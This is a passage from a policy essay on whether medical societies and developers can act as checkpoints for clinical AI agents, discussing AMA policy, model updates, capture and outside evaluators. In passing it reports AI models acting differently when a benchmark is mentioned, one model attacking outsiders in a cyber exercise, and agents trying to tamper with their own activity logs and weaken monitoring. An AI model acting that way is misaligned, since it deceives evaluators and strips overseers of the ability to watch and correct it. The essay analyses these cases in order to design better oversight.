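The AMA has used the term "augmented intelligence" in its policies since 2018 to stress that AI should help doctors rather than replace them. The policies reprinted by Tyroch generally require a qualified human who can override the AI in medical decisions, and define that person as a licensed doctor able to provide the same service without AI. The AMA also holds that specialty societies are among those best placed to set standards for AI in their fields, and that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for the systems' failures.

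Delegates at the June 2026 meeting took a similar position, adopting the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, according to an AMA press release. The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to Utah's board that month, urging it to press for strong safeguards and preserve doctors' oversight, but neither organisation could stop the pilot.

In October the AMA published a framework under which AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Becker's Hospital Review (2026). This seems to leave more room for autonomy than the June principle, since a system might eventually earn that authority. It would be a real change if the AMA also stated how much evidence is enough. A rule that always requires a doctor, however well a system performs, can protect patients from a badly aligned model, but it gives nobody a reason to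 find out whether a model is well aligned.

### Weaknesses of a professional checkpoint

Professional bodies have a narrow remit, while the newest models are general-purpose. A model that summarises scans may also write software, but a radiology society could test only its work on scans. Such tests would not cover settings like the cybersecurity exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders. A society might reasonably approve a model for one task, but a hospital could easily mistake this for a judgement that the model is safe in general.

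Updates would quickly make an approval obsolete. When peralice gave the shortcut task to the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line about a benchmark made almost no difference, with the model taking the shortcut in 53% of runs with the line and 57% without it. A society that tested 5.1 might have concluded that mentioning a test did not affect the model's conduct, and been wrong about 5.2. If a company changed a model without announcing it, the society wouldn't know to test again. A guideline can't require the company to give notice, though a contract between the hospital and the company could.

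Professional bodies also lack access to the best evidence. AISI tests models before release and can get versions without safeguards, and Anthropic can examine a model's internal activity. A medical society usually sees only what any customer sees. The AMA's policy lists many things developers should disclose, including training data, validation and known limitations, but no item covers deception or whether the model behaves differently under test. Even for topics on the list, the AMA can only advise doctors to think carefully before using a product whose maker won't disclose them. The problem may get worse. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to describe how auditing AI could become harder.

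A society with access would risk capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Few people understand both medicine and the testing of frontier models, and many of them work for developers or take their grants. The profession itself is just as likely to capture the society. The June resolution calls for AI to "integrate with the physician-led team", which is a condition about who is in charge, not how the system behaves. A profession that could block a system for misalignment would be tempted to call any system that worked without its members misaligned.

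Existing guidance is most directly open to the objection that it treats the user's duty to check output as a substitute for the system's safety. Bars, engineering societies and the College of Radiology all tell professionals to check the output. This is reasonable when the output contains everything that matters, as a citation does. It works badly for an agent that sends messages, changes records and calls on other programs, because the professional may see only a final summary. If 1,000 lawyers each catch and correct one strange action, each has done their duty, but nobody may realise that the agent has a systematic fault.

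### When the developer runs the checkpoint

Developers are better placed than professional bodies to test how AI systems behave, and some of the problems they find are serious. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that agents running its model GPT-6 Astra had tried to tamper with records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal workloads. The agents' written reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR, an outside evaluator, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

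A developer that found such behaviour before a release could hold the model back. It would then meet most of the requirements for a checkpoint, because it would be testing the conduct of a particular version and could stop that version from reaching customers, but it would not be independent. The company would set the standard, run the tests and judge the results, and it might decide differently if a competitor were further ahead or the failures were less obvious. A medical society could not overrule the decision and might never learn of it.

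A professional society could gain some influence by refusing to recommend any agent unless the developer shares its conduct tests with an outside evaluator such as AISI. The evaluator would look for deception and attempts to escape control, while the society would supply realistic cases and judge whether the agent followed the profession's norms. A developer that earns little from hospitals could ignore this condition, but that would be harder for one that wants to sell an agent to every clinic in the country, especially if insurers adopted the same condition.
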